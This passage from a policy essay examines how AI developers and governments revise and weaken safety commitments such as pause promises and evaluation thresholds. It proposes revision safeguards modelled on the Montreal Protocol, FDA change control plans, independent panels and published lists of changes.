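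Competition makes a commitment to stop harder to keep, since a developer that stops may lose customers to one that doesn't. Rivals' releases can also shift the baseline against which risk is judged. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that comparing each model with existing AI systems, instead of with what people can do without AI, can gradually normalise intolerable risk. For example, with invented numbers, if each release is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest model already available, the accepted risk can nearly double after seven releases (1.1^7 = 1.95), even though no single increase looks large.

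Commitments can also weaken for political reasons, whose timing doesn't depend on changes in models. The White House's instruction to NIST followed a change of government. The EU's delay was also a political decision, though late standards and the cost of compliance had made it easier to defend.

Several commitments were weakened just before they would have imposed a burden. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard, xAI dropped its draft thresholds after a model had exceeded them, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers either triggered early warnings or could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Three of the four leading companies that weakened promises to pause did so in revisions from September 2025 onwards.

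This timing looks suspicious, but companies often discover that a rule is badly written only when they first try to apply it. A better test is whether the company replaces the faulty rule with an equally strict one, and in these three cases no company did.

### What this means for the layering hypothesis

Tests and numbers changed first, and most aims have lasted, as the layering hypothesis predicted. The clearest example is the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, which mostly revised the control list.

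The hypothesis fails for policies. Promises to stop and rules on outside testing belong to the middle layer, but developers have revised them almost as readily as their numerical limits. The top layer has exceptions too. Anthropic rewrote its principle on acceptable risk, and the White House attacked statements of value in NIST's framework while the more detailed Playbook did not change. Zhu's category counts are not rates, so they neither support nor refute the hypothesis.

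The burden a commitment will impose at the next decision seems to predict its survival better than its layer does. This explains why a broad aim outlasts a promise to hold back a finished model, and why an existing filter outlasts a plan for a better one. It also explains part of the ranking's timing. A developer uses its tests on every major model, so their faults appear at once, whereas a promise to stop requires nothing until a model approaches the threshold. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the main exception, since the company kept to a burdensome rule when it applied. Political attacks are another, because keeping its references to diversity would have placed no burden on NIST.

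The layers also affect one another, contrary to the hypothesis's assumption that specialists can update a test without disturbing the policy above it. If a score above 60 per cent means a six-month delay, everyone who chooses the questions or decides how hard to push the model knows the consequence of a high score. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Outsiders can't easily check that, so a strict promise may last on paper while the test that should trigger it becomes more lenient.

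## Ways to govern revision

Rules become obsolete if nobody can change them, but they don't bind an author who can change them at will. A good revision procedure has to allow updates but prevent changes that weaken the rules, or at least make those changes visible. It has to cover tests as well as promises, because loosening a test can make the promise that depends on it meaningless.

### Why promises give way when they apply

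A developer that promises to pause if a model crosses a threshold gets most of the benefit early, when the promise reassures staff, customers and legislators and a pause is still unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the promise earns goodwill worth $100 million and a pause would cost $500 million. If the company sees a 10 per cent chance of having to pause, the promise has an expected cost of $50 million and is worth making. But if a model does cross the threshold, the company has already had the goodwill, and pausing costs the full $500 million. If breaking the promise would cost it $200 million in lost trust, the company saves $300 million by rewriting its policy, though it may have been sincere when it made the promise.

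The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can gain by limiting their own future choices. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this works only if others believe the commitment, and that the usual ways of making it believable, contracts and reputation, have weaknesses. Contracts cannot cover every case and are costly to enforce. Reputation works only if outsiders can monitor the company accurately and the company is patient, and a developer in a close race has little reason to be patient. Outside monitoring is also poor. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI developers define the risks, choose the criteria and judge their own compliance, and that rivals can undercut them by spending less on safety.

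Outside enforcement can make pausing the cheaper choice by adding a penalty, which in the example would have to exceed $300 million. California's maximum fine would make almost no difference, but the EU's would reach $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. Enforcement can also make the pause itself cheaper if the same rule binds the company's rivals, because fewer customers can then leave for a competitor that kept going.

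This second effect depends on enforcing the rule against everyone. Even regulation could be too hard to enforce across the board, so that mainly responsible companies comply, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Governments can also drop their requirements, as the US government did with its earlier AI safety requirements in January 2025. Penalties also do little if the company may lawfully change the text first, so they need to be paired with a revision procedure.

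### Harder procedures for principles than for tests

The most direct way to apply layering is to give each layer its own procedure for change, as the EU AI Act does. In a developer's framework, the safety team might be free to replace test questions, while changing the rule on holding back models would require approval from both the board and an independent body. Anthropic has a single procedure for its whole policy, so withdrawing the promise to pause needed no more approval than clarifying a definition would have.

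Separate revision procedures for each layer fail when somebody puts an important choice, such as a cut-off score, in the wrong layer. Choosing the procedure by the effect of the change would be safer. If any existing model would need fewer safeguards under a revised test, the change should go through the stricter procedure, whichever document contains it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phase out substances that damage the ozone layer, has used two routes for revision for decades. One, set out in the current text of the UN Environment Programme's *Article 2*, lets the parties "adjust" the limits and timetables for substances already on the treaty's lists. They work from scientific assessments and must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds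 majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries covered by Article 5 and a majority of the other parties.

An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, so the whole process takes at least about a year. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018. Some were very small, such as the 1995 change to the figure for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, recorded in the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

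Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which countries have to ratify. The 1997 amendment needed at least 20 ratifications to take effect. It then bound each further country 90 days after that country ratified it, and countries that never ratified it were not bound. The parties also used this slower route in 1990 to reword the treaty's statement of its aim (UNEP, *Annex II*, 1990).

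A change that needs ratification can allow later changes to be made by vote. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol. In the text published by the Government of Canada, it also lets the parties adjust the figures for how strongly each gas warms the climate. The parties had to ratify the amendment, but they can make these adjustments by vote.

The original treaty also made its limits harder to loosen than to tighten. The 1987 wording, in UNEP's *Article 2*, required countries to cut their consumption of the main group of substances to 80 per cent of its 1986 level from July 1993, and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The second cut would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the voting parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Tightening the limits further also took two-thirds of the voting parties, but they had to represent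 only half of consumption.

A developer could copy this default by writing a framework that lowers a cut-off on a fixed date unless an independent body agrees to keep the old one. The opposite happened with the EU's high-risk rules, where delay postponed the duties.

The comparison has limits. Countries can count tonnes of a gas, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon. The current adjustment clause refers to "adjustments and reductions" and does not expressly rule out loosening, so the main protection against it is the double majority. The vote binds countries because they first ratified a treaty that allows it. AI developers would need a common agreement or a law before a majority of them could bind the rest.

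### Dates, events and expiry

Because a yearly review can come too late, developers can add events that trigger an earlier one. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, required a review if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that the framework or the company's adherence to it had been materially undermined. The EU Code of Practice has much the same trigger. It can prompt a review when a fixed schedule would not, but the company decides what counts as reasonable grounds.

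An observable event is a better trigger. For the 200-question biology test, the framework could require a review as soon as any model answers more than 160 questions correctly. An auditor with access to the scores could check whether the review started on time. The developer could still avoid the trigger by not trying hard to get the model's best performance, so the auditor would also need to see how the developer ran the test.

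A review may end with no change, but a rule with an expiry date, like a law with a sunset clause, lapses unless somebody renews it. In AI safety, expiry dates suit permissions much better than promises. When a permission expires, such as the approval of a test as evidence that a model is safe, a company that does nothing has to fall back on stricter safeguards. But a company that promised to test its models is free of that promise once it expires, without having to do anything.

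*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to make fixed-term promises without this weakness. Special hardware would let users of AI chips commit to a set of rules for a fixed time and prove to others that they had done so. They could not revoke the commitment themselves. Any renewal would be due well before the term ended, so the other parties would have warning if someone meant to leave. With a 12-month term and renewal due after nine months, for example, they would have three months' warning. However, an irrevocable rule also locks in mistakes, which is a reason to keep the terms short.

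### Rules that a replacement must protect at least as well

A developer can also leave itself free to change how it meets a standard while promising not to lower the level of protection, as Anthropic does for its biological weapons classifiers.

This tool can fail through a series of small losses. Suppose a misuse filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and the developer treats a new filter as equivalent if it is no more than one point worse than the last. After ten replacements, the filter could stop only 89. Comparing each version with the original prevents this. But even the original level of protection can become too low as attackers improve. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the attacks known in 2025 may stop far fewer of the attacks used in 2027, so the developer has to keep updating the attacks used in testing while holding the required percentage fixed.

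Comparisons also become vague when a revision changes several things at once. A company might drop outside testing, add a longer report and call the overall protection equal. Requiring equal protection for each commitment separately would be stricter, but it would sometimes block a sensible trade-off.

### Approval by a body other than the author

The company that wants to release the model is a poor choice to decide whether a replacement is as good as what it replaces. A regulator or an independent panel could decide instead. The approver needs the power to stop a change, because otherwise a company can publish a critic's review and go ahead anyway.

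Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has useful criteria for choosing such people, although it applies them only to external reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers should know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead and have reasons to be candid. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with people there. The policy also provides for a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This check covers only procedure, so Anthropic could pass it while using a weak test that it had adopted properly.

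Outside approval fails if the approver lacks staff, information or independence. It can also cause delays, a problem that US medical regulators have partly solved.

### Medical devices that change under an approved plan

A manufacturer normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. This is awkward for AI software, which manufacturers can often improve by training it on new data. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new application.

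The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will develop and test each one and what results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The current version of the guidance, issued in August 2025, has the same three parts.

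The plan is much harder to change than the software. If a retrained model misses its performance target, the manufacturer will probably need a new application before using that model, and the FDA can take legal action against a device that departs from its plan. To change the target, a manufacturer generally has to return to the FDA, which recommends submitting a summary of the changes and, where practical, a marked-up copy of the plan. The FDA also recommends that a device's public documents describe the planned changes, the testing and the required performance.

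Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans to help diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, is an example of this. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the manufacturer, IMVARIA, compared the program's second version with the one the FDA had authorised. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Under the plan, it had to meet the original targets, and the manufacturer had to show that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version.

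| Result for the same 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. They also include zero, so the comparison does not prove that version 2 is better. The manufacturer kept version 1 for patients whose lung capacity is unknown, who made up 29 of the 300.

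A margin of 10 points is generous for a program that finds 41 per cent of cases, and repeated losses of that size would soon make it useless. The comparison with the originally authorised version limits this risk. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device because it is equivalent to an older one, the law allows the FDA to compare it only with the older device as it was before any changes under a plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a separate application.

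*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent, had these plans. The idea has spread beyond the US, and IMDRF (2025), a forum of device regulators from several countries, describes much the same kind of plan.

Frontier AI would be harder to regulate in this way. Fibresolve has one narrow use, and its results can be checked because doctors eventually establish what disease each patient had. A general-purpose model has many uses, and there is no comparable set of 300 known cases for checking a prediction about bioterrorism. The approach should work best for the parts of a safety framework that most resemble a device, such as a misuse filter or a set of test questions. It is much less suited to deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

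### Redlines and a duty to list changes

All of these tools are easier to enforce when outsiders can see what changed. A redline shows every edit, and a company can produce one in minutes. Zhu traced one Anthropic revision that came with a redline, the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy. The redline marked all five commitments that changed materially, but Anthropic's written accounts of the revision did not identify two of them.

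A redline shows punctuation edits as prominently as changes to commitments, so readers have to work out for themselves whether a commitment became weaker.

Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment separately and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing duties in the EU and the US states instead let companies explain a revision by theme.

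Zhu would accept a redline as compliance with this duty. That seems too generous, because he found that the redline did not make clear the direction of two of the five changes, and he warns that developers could comply in form only, by leaving the important edits unflagged. A list and a redline together would be better, because readers could use the list to see where to look and the redline to check whether the company left anything out.

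A list would also help auditors. An auditor who checks a company only against its current framework accepts every earlier weakening as part of the baseline. The EU's AI Office could check the lists by comparing versions, because it already receives each signatory's updated framework.

The old text has to stay available, or nobody can check the list. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file but kept the same address or version label. Anthropic does better with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, keeping former goals available in an archive.

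Even a perfect list would not stop a company from weakening its framework. The company would also decide which changes are material and might describe a mixed change as an improvement. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring companies to list each mixed change as both a strengthening and a weakening.

### Replacing a test that models now pass

The biology example, whose details are all invented, can show how the tools can be used together. A score above 60 per cent on the 200 questions still triggers a misuse filter and better protection of the weights, but the developer's latest models all score around 90 per cent, so the safety team wants to replace the questions with a supervised laboratory exercise on harmless material.

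| Stage | Who acts | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A model answers more than 160 questions correctly | The safety team has to start a review | A notice within 14 days |
| Proposal, within 60 days | The safety team designs the exercise and sets the cut-off | A summary without details that would help an attacker |
| Approval of the design | An independent panel of biologists and statisticians decides before anyone has seen a result | The decision and any dissent |
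| Trial | The safety team runs it, and the panel sends observers | Nothing until it ends |
| Adoption | The panel checks the results against the approved design; the board must also agree if any model would lose safeguards | The new text, a redline and a list of changes, before the new test takes effect |

The trial compares 200 novices who can use the model with 200 who can only search the internet. The model counts as having crossed the threshold unless the developer can show that it raises the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Suppose 30 per cent of novices succeed without the model and 34 per cent with it. The 95 per cent interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −5 to +13, so the model is below the threshold. With only 30 novices in each group, the same rates would give an interval from about −20 to +28. The developer could not rule out a gain of 15 points, and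 the safeguards would stay. The developer therefore cannot use a small, cheap trial to loosen its safeguards. Fibresolve's margin follows the same logic.

The panel also needs to know whether the new exercise protects at least as well as the old questions. The developer tries it on three earlier models that scored above 60 per cent. If the exercise clears one of them, it is not necessarily worse, because the old questions may have raised a false alarm. But that model would lose its safeguards, so both the panel and the board have to agree.

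Until they do, the old rule applies. Any model that scores above 60 per cent on the questions keeps its filter and the protection of its weights, and a new model gets both by default. If the panel is slow, the safeguards stay on for longer. The safeguards might still be too weak for a much more capable model, and the old questions could not reveal this. So before the developer releases its next major model, the panel's own experts would have to use it, and the panel would then have to agree that the existing safeguards are enough.

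Suppose the panel approves the exercise. The published list could then look like this:

| Commitment | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the test | 200 written questions | Laboratory exercise with 400 novices | Stronger, because it is closer to the real risk |
| Models tested | All new models | New models that score above 60 per cent on the old questions | Weaker, because fewer models take the main test |
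| Result that requires safeguards | A score above 60 per cent | A gain of 15 points that the developer cannot rule out | Weaker for one of three earlier models; same result for the other two |
| Time needed for a result | One day | About six months | Weaker, because warnings arrive later |

A normal announcement would probably focus on the first row. Outsiders would be most interested in the third, because it shows that a particular model is about to lose its safeguards. The panel's approval would last 12 months. If nobody renewed it, the developer would have to return to the old cut-off, under which nearly all of its models need the safeguards.

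### Objections

Developers can object that all this is too slow, and Anthropic dropped board approval of its tests for much the same reason. Mueller and Yoo note more generally that democratic accountability often makes decisions slower. A six-month trial is also long, since a new model may appear before it ends.

Much of the delay is avoidable, because only changes that could reduce protection need to wait. A developer can add harder questions or lower a cut-off at once and have the panel check the change later. It can also get a plan for routine replacements approved in advance, as device manufacturers do. During the remaining delay, a filter that turns out to be unnecessary still blocks legitimate biologists. That seems acceptable when the risk is mass casualties, but a similar delay would be harder to justify for a chatbot that occasionally gives bad legal advice, where a simpler procedure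 would do.

Capture is a harder problem. A panel could gradually come to see every request from a developer as reasonable. Few people understand these tests well, and many of them work for AI companies, used to, or would like to. Mueller and Yoo observe that the people with the most expertise often have different interests from the public, while those best placed to represent the public often lack the technical knowledge.

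Conflict-of-interest rules help keep the panel independent, and paying it from a common fund instead of through the company it judges would too. Publishing dissents and lists of changes gives outsiders a chance to notice a panel that approves everything. None of these measures guarantees independence, but Mueller and Yoo also warn against rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unachievable ideal. In most cases, the realistic alternative is a company that approves its own changes, and even a partly captured panel would probably stop the worst of them.

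The hardest objection to answer is that developers will promise less, or more vaguely, if they cannot easily change their promises. Strict consequences can also distort judgements about whether a model has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report this as one of the arguments for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that promises need not be ironclad to push a company to work on safeguards, as long as falling short would be embarrassing.

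He is probably right that embarrassment can influence companies a good deal, and Anthropic's completed Roadmap goal fits his view. But a company is embarrassed only if people notice, which is a good reason for the duty to list changes. That duty leaves a company free to revise whatever it likes, so it should discourage ambitious promises much less than a veto would.

The objection is largely correct about vetoes as long as frameworks are voluntary, because a developer that chooses its own promises can always respond to a stricter procedure by promising less. A law can prevent this by setting a minimum that does not depend on the company's framework, as Article 55 of the AI Act does in general terms. Legislators could then require outside approval only for the few changes that matter most, such as a looser cut-off or a weaker rule on holding back models, and leave developers free to experiment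 above the minimum. Amodei writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A revision procedure can support a developer that is willing to do so, but it needs legal backing to constrain one that no longer is.
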